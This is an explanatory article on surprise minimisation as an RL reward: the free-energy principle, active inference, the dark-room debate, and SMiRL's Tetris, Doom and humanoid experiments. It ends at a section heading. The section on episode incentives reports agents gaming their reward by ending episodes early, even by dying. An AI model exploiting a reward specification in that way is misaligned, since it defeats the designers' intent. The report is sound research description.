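# Surprise minimisation as a reward, and the free-energy principle as an algorithm

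## What surprise and free energy measure, and how they become a reward

Surprise minimisation is the idea that a system should act to make its own sensations predictable. In artificial intelligence it is used as a reward. A program that controls a robot or a game character scores each moment by how well a statistical model predicted it, and learns behaviour that earns good scores. Much of the inspiration comes from the free-energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that living things persist by staying within a small range of expected states. Active inference, a family of methods that grew out of the theory, treats perceiving, learning and acting as ways of reducing a single quantity called variational free energy.

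Another school of research rewards agents for the reverse, seeking out what they cannot yet predict. Both schools want agents with a good world model, a learned model that predicts future states or observations from past ones and from actions. Whether avoiding surprise helps an agent learn such a model depends a good deal on how surprise is defined and how the measured value is used.

### Reinforcement learning and intrinsic reward

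Reinforcement learning methods train a program to act through trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes this as a loop between an agent and its environment. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the position and joint angles of a robot. The agent picks an action using a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions. The state then changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent tries to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, so it may take an action with a low reward now if that leads to higher rewards later. If the agent sees only part of the state, for instance through a camera, the information it receives is called an observation.

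A model-free agent learns its policy directly from experience. A model-based agent also learns a world model, where it can try out actions before taking them in the world.

The reward usually comes from a designer, who picks a game score or the distance to a goal. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) calls this an extrinsic reward. The agent computes an intrinsic reward from its own experience or model. Designers usually combine the two in a weighted sum, r = α r_int + β r_ext, where either weight can be zero. Intrinsic rewards are useful when extrinsic rewards are rare, because an agent that explores at random may never receive an extrinsic reward to learn from. *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that access to a world model lets a designer define a wide variety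 of intrinsic signals, and surprise is among the simplest.

### Surprise and prediction error

The surprise of an outcome x is −ln p(x), where p(x) is the probability a model assigned to x beforehand. Using the natural logarithm gives surprise in nats. An outcome with probability 1 has a surprise of 0 nats, the result of a fair coin toss has ln 2, or about 0.69, and a one-in-a-hundred event has about 4.61. Because of the logarithm, the surprises of independent events add up, so two coin tosses have a total surprise of about 1.39 nats.

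For a continuous quantity, p is a probability density. Under a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an observation of 0 has a surprise of 0.92 nats and an observation of 3 has a surprise of 5.42. Under a narrow enough bell curve, the surprise of the most likely value is negative, because a density can exceed 1. The zero point depends on the units of measurement, so only differences between surprises are meaningful.

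The difference between those two observations is 4.5, which is half of 3 squared. In general, for a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

−ln p(x) = (x − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²).

If σ is fixed, the last term is a constant and surprise is the squared prediction error, rescaled and shifted. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 measures of surprise from neuroscience and machine learning. It states that, for observations with many components, such as images, squared error and surprise rank events alike when the model's forecast is a Gaussian with the same fixed variance in every direction.

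Many machine-learning systems rely on this equivalence between surprise and squared error, usually without comment. It no longer holds once the model sets its own σ. If a prediction is off by 1, the surprise is 1.42 nats when σ is 1 and 48.6 nats when σ is 0.1. The squared error is 1 in both cases because, unlike surprise, it doesn't depend on how confident the model was.

Neither number measures how much an agent learns. Suppose an agent knows that a coin is fair. Every toss costs 0.69 nats, for ever, and teaches it nothing. Now suppose a trick coin has either two heads or two tails, and the agent does not know which. The first toss again costs 0.69 nats, but it settles the matter, and all later tosses cost nothing. Modirshanechi and colleagues therefore keep surprise apart from "Bayesian surprise", which measures how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026),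 in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, turn the distinction into a subtraction:

information gain = expected surprise − irreducible surprise.

The irreducible part is the surprise that would remain even if the agent knew exactly how the world works. Subtracting it leaves 0.69 − 0.69 = 0 for the fair coin and 0.69 − 0 = 0.69 for the trick coin.

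*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) shows that if an agent's reward equals the surprise of its observation, its expected reward is the entropy of its forecast. The agent can therefore keep collecting reward from randomness it already understands, such as flips of the fair coin. An agent penalised for surprise will sensibly leave the fair coin alone, but if it looks only one step ahead, it will also leave the trick coin alone and so never find out which kind it is.

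### Which model does the scoring

The formula −ln p(x) says nothing until someone chooses p, and the systems in this field choose very different ones.

One way to measure surprise is with a density over visited states, a running estimate of how common each state has been in the agent's history. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) fits a density p to the states of the current episode and rewards the agent with ln p(s), the negative of surprise. State entropy is the average surprise of the states an agent visits, measured under their true distribution. The average surprise under a fitted density is never lower than the state entropy, and equals it when the fit is exact. An agent that earns more of this reward therefore lowers an upper bound on its state entropy.

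Another choice is a forward model, which predicts the next state from the current state and the action. The agent then receives no penalty for reaching a new state if the model predicted it.

Active inference adds a distribution over preferred outcomes, called prior preferences. The designer gives high probability to the outcomes the agent should bring about, so "surprising" then means roughly "unwanted".

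An invented example shows how much these differ. An agent walks many laps round a ring of ten rooms, always in the same direction. One room is a kitchen. The designer's preference distribution gives the kitchen probability 0.91 and each of the other nine rooms 0.01.

| Model that scores the agent | Surprise during the walk (nats) | Behaviour with the least surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Density over visited states | 2.30 in every room | Stop in any one room |
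| Forward model, after training | 0 in every room | Walking and stopping are equally good |
| Preferred outcomes | 0.09 in the kitchen, 4.61 elsewhere | Go to the kitchen and stay there |

The same walk is highly surprising, not surprising at all, or surprising nine-tenths of the time. State entropy follows the pattern in the top row. It is 2.30 nats for an agent that divides its time evenly among the rooms, and 0.50 nats for one that spends 91% of its time in a single room and divides the rest evenly among the others.

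A forward model gives this agent no reason to do anything, because every transition in the ring is certain. If some of the doors led to random rooms, the model would steer the agent away from those doors. A preference distribution can also fail to guide the agent. If the designer gives all ten rooms probability 0.1, every room has a surprise of 2.30 nats, and the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. Furutanpey and Dustdar use uniform preferences on purpose, so that the preference term is the same for every plan and drops out of the agent's decision.

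### Variational free energy

So far the agent could look up p(x) directly. Usually it cannot, because its observations have hidden causes. To find the probability of a camera image, an agent would have to add up the probability of that image under every possible arrangement of objects and lighting. Variational free energy is a way round the sum. It depends on three things: the observation o, a generative model p(s, o) of how hidden states s and observations occur together, and a belief q(s), the probabilities that the agent currently assigns to the hidden states. In one form,

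F = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o).

The last term is the surprise of the observation. The first is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the belief q(s) is from the posterior p(s|o), the belief that Bayes' rule would give after seeing o. The divergence is the average, under q, of ln q(s) − ln p(s|o). It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so F is never smaller than surprise. F is useful because it can also be written as the average, under q, of ln q(s) − ln p(s, o), which an agent with a generative model can compute without the impossible sum.

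In a simple example with two hidden states, a stove is either lit or out, and the agent's model gives each a prior probability of 0.5. A thermometer reads "warm" with probability 0.8 if the stove is lit and 0.2 if it is out. Under the model, a "warm" reading therefore has probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and its surprise is 0.69 nats. By Bayes' rule, the agent's probability that the stove is lit rises to 0.8 after this reading.

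| Belief that the stove is lit | Divergence from the posterior | Free energy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (unchanged) | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 (correct) | 0 | 0.69 |
| 1.0 (overconfident) | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| 0 (wrong) | 1.61 | 2.30 |

An agent that keeps its flat belief has a free energy of 0.92. As its belief moves towards the correct posterior, free energy falls to 0.69, the surprise of the reading. It can't fall further, because that surprise does not depend on what the agent believes afterwards. Overshooting to certainty gives the same free energy here as not updating. Updating correctly lowers free energy by 0.22 nats, which is also the Bayesian surprise of the reading, a measure of how far the agent's belief moved.

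The agent can only get its surprise below 0.69 nats by acting to change what it observes. Here even that doesn't help, because "cold" also has a probability of 0.5 and so is equally surprising. Suppose instead that the agent's model gives a lit stove a prior probability of 0.9. The surprise is then 0.30 nats for "warm" and 1.35 for "cold". If the stove is out, the average surprise of a reading is 1.14 nats, and if the agent lights it, the average falls to 0.51. The agent now behaves as though it wants to be warm, although only the prior has changed. Active inference specifies goals in this way, by making some observations more probable than others under the agent's model. If all observations were equally probable, the agent would have no reason to act.

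*Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) lists three ways an organism can lower its free energy: it can change its beliefs (perception), the parameters of its model (learning), or the world (action). When an agent is choosing an action, the observation that the action will produce has not arrived yet, so active inference agents that plan ahead compare plans using a further score, expected free energy. Variational free energy takes its name and some of its mathematics from physics, but it is a function of data and probabilities.

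### Prediction error as a loss and as a reward

If a forward model predicts a value of 2 and the observed value is 3, the squared error is 1. That error can be used in two separate ways.

One way to use surprise is as a loss, the quantity that a training algorithm reduces by adjusting the model's parameters. After the adjustment, the model's next prediction in the same situation is closer to the observed value of 3. The observation does not change. Nearly every world model learns in a similar way, and variational free energy is itself a standard training loss in machine learning, where it is called the negative evidence lower bound.

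The other is to turn it into a reward. The agent can receive −1 for going where its prediction failed, which shifts its policy away from such places, or +1, which shifts its policy towards them. The positive version is a curiosity reward, an intrinsic reward for surprise, novelty or learning.

The difference matters because, on a fixed set of data, a model can lower its loss only by predicting those data better. An agent rewarded for low error can also lower its error by going where prediction is easy. Its model of everywhere else then stays as poor as before, so a low average error is no longer evidence of a good model.

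Noise has different effects when surprise is a training loss and when it is a reward. When a model trains on a fixed record of fair coin tosses, the irreducible surprise of 0.69 nats per toss is the same for all parameters, so it does not affect which parameters are best. When surprise is a reward, the agent can choose how many coins to toss, and the irreducible surprise may dominate its behaviour.

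Using prediction error as a loss therefore doesn't require using it as a reward. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) tests 24 intrinsic rewards in a common agent based on DreamerV3, a model-based system that trains its policy on imagined experience. The world model keeps its own training loss whatever the reward, and the software prevents the reward from altering the model's parameters directly, so a reward can change the model only through the experience it leads the agent to collect. Several of the 24 reward the agent for prediction error, so the policy is trained to seek error while the world model is trained to reduce it. These aims are compatible because the policy finds the places where the model is wrong, and training on those places corrects the model.

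Active inference instead treats action, perception and learning as minimising the same quantity, variational free energy (*Active inference and learning*, 2016). This is attractive as a formal description, since one function does depend on all three, but they lower it in different ways. In the stove example, updating beliefs closed the gap between free energy and surprise, while lighting the stove changed the surprise itself. Machine learning has a great deal of evidence that the belief updating works well, but that isn't evidence that choosing actions to reduce surprise does too.

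### Early history

Of the two ideas, the curiosity reward became an algorithm first. Schmidhuber (2010) dates reward for prediction error to 1990 and reward for expected improvement in prediction to 1991. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) explains the reasons for the change. It already uses the term "world model" for a module that learns to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In the original scheme, the controller earned reinforcement whenever the world model's predictions didn't match reality. As the model improved in some situation, the controller earned less reinforcement there, grew "bored" and moved on. The flaw was that in a partly random world, the controller would settle on the parts that nobody can predict, such as the toss of a fair coin.

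Schmidhuber fixed this by adding a second module that estimates how reliable the world model's predictions are, and rewarding the controller for changes in that reliability. The controller then gets no reward for pure noise in the long run, because the model does not get better at predicting it. In a test world with 100 states, whose reactions were partly deterministic and partly random, the model's error on the deterministic reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration. The world was tiny and random exploration is a weak baseline, but both the problem and the outline of its solution had been written down by 1991.

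The free-energy principle came from neuroscience, separately from that discussion, and *A free energy principle for the brain* appeared in 2006. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (2009), Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel applied the idea to the control of behaviour and asked whether an agent needs rewards at all. They summarised their argument as "if you search out things you expect, you will avoid surprises." They argued that an animal can exist only in a limited range of states, as a fish can exist only in water, so it must keep the average surprise of its states low over time. It cannot compute surprise, because it cannot carry out the required sum over hidden causes, but it can compute free energy, which is an upper bound on surprise. Perception tightens the bound by improving the animal's beliefs, and action changes its sensory input until the input fits those beliefs.

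Friston and colleagues demonstrated this with the mountain car, a standard problem in which a car must park near the top of a hill too steep for its engine, so it has to back up the opposite slope first to gain momentum. They first added forces to the landscape that carried the car to the goal from wherever it was. Over 16 trials with its own actions switched off, the agent learned to expect the car to move this way. Then they removed the extra forces and switched action on. The car's real motion no longer matched the agent's expectations, so the agent acted to cancel the difference, and the car reversed up the far slope and climbed to the goal. It held its course when the simulation added an unexpected gust of wind. When they lowered the agent's confidence in its expectations, the car rocked back and forth with less purpose, and at the lowest setting it could not overcome gravity.

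This simulation has a goal even though it has no reward function. The experimenters chose the desired states, tuned the training landscape until it led to them, and gave the agent's model equations of the correct form. They showed that expectations can replace a reward once somebody has supplied the right ones. The simulation doesn't show where an agent would get such expectations by itself, or whether it would learn much about the rest of its world if it acted only to confirm them.

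The 2010 review *The free-energy principle: a unified brain theory?* presented the principle as a general account of the brain, and engineers then used it in two ways. Berseth and colleagues took the idea that organisms keep their surprise low and made low surprise the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. Others kept the aim of doing without rewards. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) describes a growing body of work in which agents minimise expected free energy with no explicit reward or value function, often performing comparably to classical reinforcement learning on standard benchmarks.

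## The dark room: why an agent that avoids surprise might do nothing

An organism that acts only to avoid surprise should, it seems, find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing unexpected happens in such a room. Yet animals play and explore, and most people would find a few days in the room unbearable. Critics of the free-energy principle call this the dark-room problem.

In their 2009 mountain-car paper, Friston and colleagues remarked that friends "invariably" raised the dark-room objection on first meeting the theory, and conceded that the scenario describes going to bed rather well. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, discussed the objection in a dialogue between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, then applied it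 to predictive processing, a group of theories that take the mind's core aim to be minimising prediction error. Two groups of defenders replied, and Sun and Firestone answered both. More recently, Lundh (2026), in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, defended the theory against a restatement of the objection by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith.

### Two rooms in numbers

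Suppose an agent can sit in either of two rooms. The lit room shows one of four equally likely sights at each step, and the dark room is always black. If surprise is the negative log of a sight's probability in that room, the agent's average surprise per step is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, in the lit room and 0 in the dark room. The agent already knows these probabilities exactly, so learning cannot lower its surprise in the lit room, and it will choose the dark room if its only goal is to minimise surprise.

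Friston's main reply, in the dialogue with Thornton and Clark, is that this calculation uses the wrong probabilities. An organism measures surprise against its own model, which evolution and experience have shaped to fit how its species lives. Suppose the agent's model gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and each of the four sights a probability of 0.2475.

| Probabilities used for scoring | Lit room (nats per step) | Dark room (nats per step) |
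|---|---|---|
| How often each sight occurs in that room | 1.39 | 0 |
| What the agent's kind expects | 1.40 | 4.61 |

The agent now chooses to leave the dark room. With a different model it would stay, and Friston points out that some animals are adapted to caves. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* goes further and calls the problem a "misapprehension" about what surprise means.

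The reversal requires darkness to be less probable than each single sight in the lit room, which here means a probability below 0.2. If the lit room has 1,000 equally likely sights instead of four, each has a probability of 0.00099 and a surprise of 6.92 nats. Darkness still has a surprise of 4.61 nats, so it is the better choice again. Expecting darkness only rarely is therefore not enough to make an agent prefer the lit room, because the outcome also depends on how finely its model divides up what it sees.

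Ordinary learning can also undo the reversal. Suppose the agent's probabilities come from 101 past observations, 25 of each lit sight and one of darkness. Someone locks it in the dark for 25 steps, and it keeps updating its counts. It has now seen darkness 26 times and each lit sight 25 times, so when the door opens, staying is less surprising than leaving.

### Expectations that evidence cannot change

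The main reply therefore needs an expectation that persists despite contrary evidence. Sun and Firestone illustrate this difficulty with the example of a thirsty person who predicts that they will drink water. The person can remove the mismatch between the prediction and a dry mouth either by finding water or by no longer predicting a drink. The second is often easier, so it is unclear why the person would act.

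One answer is that an agent cannot revise some of its predictions. The philosopher Colin Klein, as reported by Sun and Firestone, objects that people do revise the prediction "I drink when I'm thirsty" if the water is unsafe, or if they are fasting or on hunger strike. If the prediction listed every exception in advance, it would only describe what people do without explaining it.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, answer the dark-room problem by giving predictions different degrees of confidence, which they call precision. On their account, organisms are born with very confident predictions that they will be fed and watered, and these "optimistic" predictions drive action because the body's state keeps contradicting them. A hunger striker temporarily holds an ideological expectation with more confidence than the bodily one. This is more flexible than a fixed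 list, but it lets the theorist assign the confidence after seeing what the person did.

In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, their answer to the replies, Sun and Firestone add that whether a prediction is optimistic depends on what the person wants. An ascetic's optimistic prediction is a day of solitary meditation, while someone else's is a feast. People also make predictions they hope will prove false. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may bring less cash or ask friends to keep watch. If predictions worked by making themselves come true, this one should make the person drink more.

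### Who supplies the expectations

An agent's expectations can't come only from what usually happens to it. *The Problems with Prediction* quotes Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw, who ask whether someone who has been poor all their life should refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be unfamiliar. A defender of surprise minimisation can reply that a deeper expectation of having enough to eat outweighs the history of poverty, but that expectation then has to come from somewhere other than the history.

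Thornton illustrates how much the choice matters with four imaginary camera robots filming a football match. All four minimise surprise, and each sees a pink blob appear in the corner of its image. The first computes probabilities from light and solid shapes, and crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. The second uses the statistics of the image itself, finds nothing unusual and does nothing. The third relies on local texture and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. The fourth knows about football and the wider world, recognises the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees.

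Friston answers that only one of these models will have the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that evolution, or the robots' designer, would select it. Clark objects that this assumes a job for the robots and a period over which to average, and that the theory specifies neither. The objection matters in practice for an artificial agent, because its designer has to choose both.

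In the 2009 mountain-car simulation, the agent learned to expect the landscape to carry its car uphill. Friston and colleagues described the goal as a bell-shaped distribution over the car's position and speed, centred on the parking place. They then searched numerically for training forces that would make the car's long-run behaviour match this distribution, and gave the agent information about the random pushes that moved the car during training.

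The test ran with learning switched off. If it had stayed on, the agent might have learned that the real hill does not carry cars upwards, just as the agent in the dark room learned to expect darkness. The simulation therefore doesn't show that an expectation meant to drive action would last if the agent kept learning from experience.

The experimenters granted that one could say they had "done all the hard work". They replied that the agent never had to work out a policy, only a model of its sensations, and that the desired states were in their minds, not the agent's. This describes the agent fairly, but the designer still has just as much work to do.

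In a second simulation in the same paper, the experimenters gave an agent the expectation that it would move along a Lorenz attractor, a chaotic looping path, in a world where anything left alone comes to rest. The agent was so confident in this expectation that it pushed itself round the loops, even against outside forces. The experimenters had to choose the loops, because avoiding surprise did not favour them over any other path.

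### Reward under another name

If a designer can write any goal into the probabilities, the agent's expectations may just be rewards in different notation. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020), a paper by proponents, states that any scheme that optimises an objective can be recast as minimising surprise, by setting the agent's preferences to the optimal values.

The translation takes one line. Given a reward r(o) for each outcome o, set

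p(o) = exp(r(o)) / Z, so that −ln p(o) = −r(o) + ln Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since ln Z is the same for every outcome, the outcome with the least surprise is the one with the most reward. In the two-room example, darkness costs 3.21 nats more than a lit sight. An agent with a reward of 3.21 for each step in the light, and 0 in the dark, would make exactly the same choices.

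Beren Millidge, who co-wrote one of the replies to Sun and Firestone, later reached a similar verdict about active inference as a whole. *A Retrospective on Active Inference* (2024) describes it as "essentially isomorphic" to reinforcement learning, with a technical difference in how the two encode reward. That difference can affect behaviour. An agent that minimises surprise under its preferences always seeks the most probable outcome, whereas one that minimises the divergence between the outcomes it brings about and those it prefers tries to match the whole distribution. In the example, the second agent would spend 1% of its time in the dark. Millidge found that divergence objectives lead to exploration, but saw no particular practical advantage in them over adding an exploration bonus to ordinary reinforcement learning.

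The translation matters more to philosophers, because predictive processing was supposed to explain action without desires. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, argue that only one of two versions of the theory does this. In the optimistic version, one set of predictions both describes the world and drives action, so a hungry agent predicts that it will be fed. In the newer version, the agent scores plans by expected free energy and keeps its preferred outcomes separate from its beliefs about where it is. It can believe it is in the dark and prefer the light, which Junker and colleagues count as having a desire.

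The newer version is the better design for an agent that also has to learn a world model, because separate distributions for forecasts and preferences let the agent correct its forecast without changing the preference the designer set. With a single distribution, the probability of 0.01 that drives the agent out of the dark room is a very poor forecast for an agent sitting in it, and correcting the forecast removes the reason to leave. *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019) studies the problem in a simulated agent and instead attributes the paradox mainly to the long-standing belief that agents should have accurate world models.

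### Could anything count against it?

Thornton framed the objection that the theory is empty as a dilemma. If theorists can assume an organism has any expectations they like, the dark room is no longer a problem, but the claim that organisms minimise surprise becomes true by definition. If they can't, the claim has content but predicts very stupid behaviour. Sun and Firestone compare the first option to B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky replied that "reinforcing" then explains nothing. In the same way, a theorist can say that people dance because they predict they won't stay still.

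Friston accepts part of this criticism. In the dialogue, he calls the tautology deliberate and compares it to natural selection, where the fit are those that survive. He adds that the free-energy bound also explains why creatures that act adaptively must perceive. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, call the principle a framework whose value lies in the testable models it generates, for instance of eye movements. Sun and Firestone respond that one can still test whether the framework covers everything about the mind. Miłkowski and Litwin (2022), in *Testable or bust*, are harsher, describing predictive processing as a universal modelling tool with unrestricted degrees of freedom.

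Van de Cruys and colleagues give the most concrete answer. They say that once an organism's body, niche and initial expectations are specified, all its later behaviour must follow from minimising long-term prediction error. This is a real test if researchers can establish the expectations without inferring them from the behaviour, which is hard in animals. The designer of an artificial agent wrote its expectations down as probabilities and can look them up, so the charge of unfalsifiability is much weaker, and the question becomes how well the agent performs.

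### Hunger, long horizons and a changing world

The most natural of the other replies is that the agent would get hungry and leave. But hunger in a dark room is easy to predict, as Klein points out: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die." Hunger is surprising only under a model that gives it a low probability however often it occurs. So this reply is the main reply again, applied to sensations from inside the body. Sun and Firestone imagine a room where a drip and a thermostat keep the body in perfect balance, and doubt that anyone would stay there either.

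Seth and colleagues argue that leaving the room raises prediction error now, but what the agent learns outside lets it keep error lower later. Whether the agent leaves can depend on how far ahead it looks. Suppose surprise in the dark room is 0 nats per step for 50 steps. The agent then becomes hungry, and because its model gives hunger a fixed probability of 0.001, surprise rises to 6.91 nats per step. In the lit room, which has food, surprise is always 1.39 nats per step. An agent that plans 62 steps ahead stays in the dark room, and one that plans 63 steps ahead leaves. Sun and Firestone complain that the defenders never say how far ahead the agent looks.

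Without the hunger, however, the dark room gives the lower total surprise over any number of steps. Seth and colleagues rely on expected free energy, which also credits a plan for the information it would gain, and they maintain that this information-gain term arises naturally from the mathematics. Millidge disagrees in a retrospective, arguing that expected free energy does not follow directly from a standard Bayesian treatment and that the existing derivations were either wrong or largely assumed their conclusion. A designer can still include the term, but is then choosing to reward learning. Sun and Firestone doubt that learning is a sufficient motive for people, who replay favourite songs and, when terminally ill, take the trip they always wanted.

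The last reply does not require the agent to have special expectations. Friston and colleagues observed in 2009 that the world keeps changing, so no agent can maintain a dark room for ever. If the roof leaks or a predator gets in, even an agent that cares only about familiar sensations has to act to preserve them. This reply applies only in disruptive environments, which Berseth and colleagues chose for SMiRL.

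## SMiRL: an agent rewarded for familiar states

SMiRL, short for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning", gives an agent the sole goal of keeping surprise low. It relies on environments where disruptive events keep happening on their own, so that the agent has a reason to act. Berseth and colleagues call such environments unstable. *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos* (Berseth, 2020) gives the example of an agent exposed to changing weather. If the agent learns to build a house, it experiences less of that change, and nobody has to reward the building work.

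### One step of the algorithm

During an episode, the agent maintains a density p over the states it has visited since the episode began. Each step then runs as follows:

1. The policy chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new state s.
2. The agent receives the reward r = ln p(s), where p is the density from before s arrived.
3. The agent adds s to its record of the episode and refits p to the longer record.

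A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy from the steps collected in this way. When a new episode starts, the agent discards the density but keeps the policy.

Suppose a world has only two states, A and B, and the agent has visited A three times and B once. A common way to turn these counts into probabilities is add-one smoothing, which adds one imaginary visit to each state so that no state has a probability of zero. The probability of A is then (3 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 2/3, and that of B is 1/3. Going to A earns a reward of ln(2/3) = −0.41, and going to B earns ln(1/3) = −1.10. Each visit raises that state's count by one, which changes the rewards for the next step.

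| Visits to A and B so far | Reward for going to A | Reward for going to B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | −0.41 | −1.10 |
| 4 and 1 (after choosing A) | −0.34 | −1.25 |
| 3 and 2 (after choosing B) | −0.56 | −0.85 |

Berseth points out that the agent can therefore increase its reward either by going to states that are already familiar or by going to states that will make its later experience more familiar. Most of the interesting behaviour comes from the second strategy.

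Suppose the agent in the example is in a place where chance puts it in A or B at every step, but it can close a door behind it to stay in B for good. Over the next step alone, closing the door produces 1.10 nats of surprise, and leaving it open produces 0.75 on average. Over five steps the totals are almost equal, at 3.74 and 3.73 nats. Over six steps closing the door produces less surprise, 4.19 nats against 4.46, because each step in B makes the next one less surprising. An agent that learns to maximise its total reward over a long enough period will close the door.

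### Why the policy must see the density

In this scheme, the same state can earn different rewards at different times. Going to A earns −0.41 after three visits to A and one to B, but −1.10 after one visit to A and three to B. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the current state and action determine the expected reward. If a policy received only the current state, its reward would change over time in ways that its input could not explain.

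Berseth and colleagues therefore give the policy three inputs: the state, the parameters of the density, and the number of steps so far. The parameters show what is familiar now, and the step count shows how easily that can change. If A makes up 75% of a record of four steps, one visit to B lowers A's share to 60%. After 400 steps, the same visit lowers it only to 74.8%. With all three inputs, the reward is again a fixed function of what the policy receives and does, although the density keeps changing.

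This can double the size of the input. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from Berseth's group, uses densities whose parameters form a grid as large as the observation. Most of its agents process the observation and the parameter grid with separate neural networks, then combine the results.

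### Deriving the reward from state entropy

The reward comes from an inequality. Let d be the true distribution of the states that a policy brings about. Its entropy is H(d) = −E[ln d(s)], where E is the average over states drawn from d. If the agent scores those states with a fitted density p instead, its average surprise is

−E[ln p(s)] = H(d) + KL[d || p].

The divergence is never negative, so the average surprise can't be lower than the entropy. If an agent is in A 90% of the time but its density gives A a probability of 0.75, the entropy is 0.33 nats, the average surprise is 0.40, and the divergence accounts for the difference of 0.07. Adding up the steps of an episode gives

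Σ H(s_t) ≤ −Σ E[ln p_{t−1}(s_t)],

where p_{t−1} is the density just before step t. With the reward ln p_{t−1}(s_t), maximising the expected total pushes down the right-hand side, and with it a ceiling on the entropy.

The inequality treats the density as fixed while the state varies, but in SMiRL both come from the same episode. Suppose a coin toss at the start puts the agent in A or B for the whole episode. Across many episodes, the state at any given step has an entropy of 0.69 nats. After two visits, however, the density gives the agent's current state a probability of 0.75, for a surprise of 0.29 nats, and the surprise keeps falling from there. The average surprise is then below the entropy, so it is no longer an upper bound. The reward therefore discourages variety within an episode but barely penalises variety between episodes.

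### Tetris, Doom, humanoids and a haunted house

Berseth and colleagues tested SMiRL without any task reward in a maze with enemies, two video games, and simulated humanoid bodies. For the maze and the games, where the agent picks from a short list of actions, they used DQN, which learns to estimate the total future reward of each action. For the humanoids, they used TRPO, which adjusts a policy in small steps. They ran the DQN experiments with 6 random seeds and the TRPO experiments with 12. They compared SMiRL with ICM and RND, two curiosity methods that reward novelty, and with an "oracle" trained on the task reward.

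They used a small version of Tetris, with a board 4 cells wide and 10 high and pieces made of three squares. Berseth reports that after 2,000 epochs of training, the SMiRL agent played almost perfectly and without dying, on par with the oracle. It learned to clear rows because of its density, which treats each cell of the board as a separate yes-or-no variable and records how often the cell has been full. If a cell near the top has been full in one frame out of 50, finding it full again has a surprise of 3.91 nats, and finding it empty has a surprise of 0.02. A rising pile fills many such cells at once. Berseth shows the density concentrating on the bottom row as the game goes on, so clearing rows keeps the board looking as it usually does. The ICM agent earned its reward by making increasingly varied patterns of blocks, and its game scores got worse over time.

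Tetris suits the method unusually well because a nearly empty board is the only steady one that a player can maintain. A full board would be just as predictable if it could last, but it ends the game.

Hugessen and colleagues ran the same game again with five seeds, and their surprise-minimising agent consistently survived all 200 steps of an episode. They found surprise a better learning signal than the game's own reward, which was 0 at every step except for −100 on losing. That reward gave an agent very little to learn from until the game was over, whereas the density scores every move.

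The second game was VizDoom, a research version of the shooter Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. The agent learned to dodge the fireballs. An exploding fireball fills the screen with an unusual image, so here too the surprising event is one a player would want to avoid.

The humanoid tests placed a simulated body at the edge of a cliff or on a treadmill. At the cliff, the agent learned to brace itself against the ground, which made it much less likely to fall off. On the treadmill, it learned to jump forward, which kept it on for longer. The ICM agent jumped off the cliff and rolled around on the treadmill, since falling produces a wide variety of body positions. SMiRL rewards steady poses in general, not standing upright in particular, which may be why bracing was enough.

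The maze, called HauntedHouse, tests whether an agent will accept surprise now to have less later. Enemies pursue the agent, and it can escape only through parts of the maze it has not yet seen in that episode. Its surprise rises during the escape and falls once it has left the enemies behind. Closing the door in the two-state example involves the same trade-off, but here the agent had to learn from experience that the maze had a calm part.

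### An incentive to end the episode

These results depended on a change to the games. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so with yes-or-no cells every step earns a reward of zero or less. At −0.41 per step, ten steps add up to −4.1 and a hundred add up to −41. An agent can therefore improve its total by ending the episode early, even by getting killed. Berseth and colleagues found that their agents did this, so they fixed the episode length. They used "god mode", a setting in which nothing can kill the player, and soft resets, which restart the game after a death while the episode continues.

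The agents therefore learned to avoid unusual states during a period that the designers had fixed in advance. They didn't discover for themselves that staying alive was beneficial. This is awkward for a method inspired by the idea that organisms persist by avoiding surprise, because under the plain reward an agent minimises its total surprise by dying early.

For continuous states, surprise can be negative, so a longer episode can earn more reward rather than less. Changing the units, for instance from metres to centimetres, can reverse this incentive. Hugessen and colleagues subtract a running average from the reward before training, so that an average step earns about 0. This removes most of the gain from ending an episode early, but it is another design choice that affects whether the agent tries to survive.

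### Stable and unstable environments

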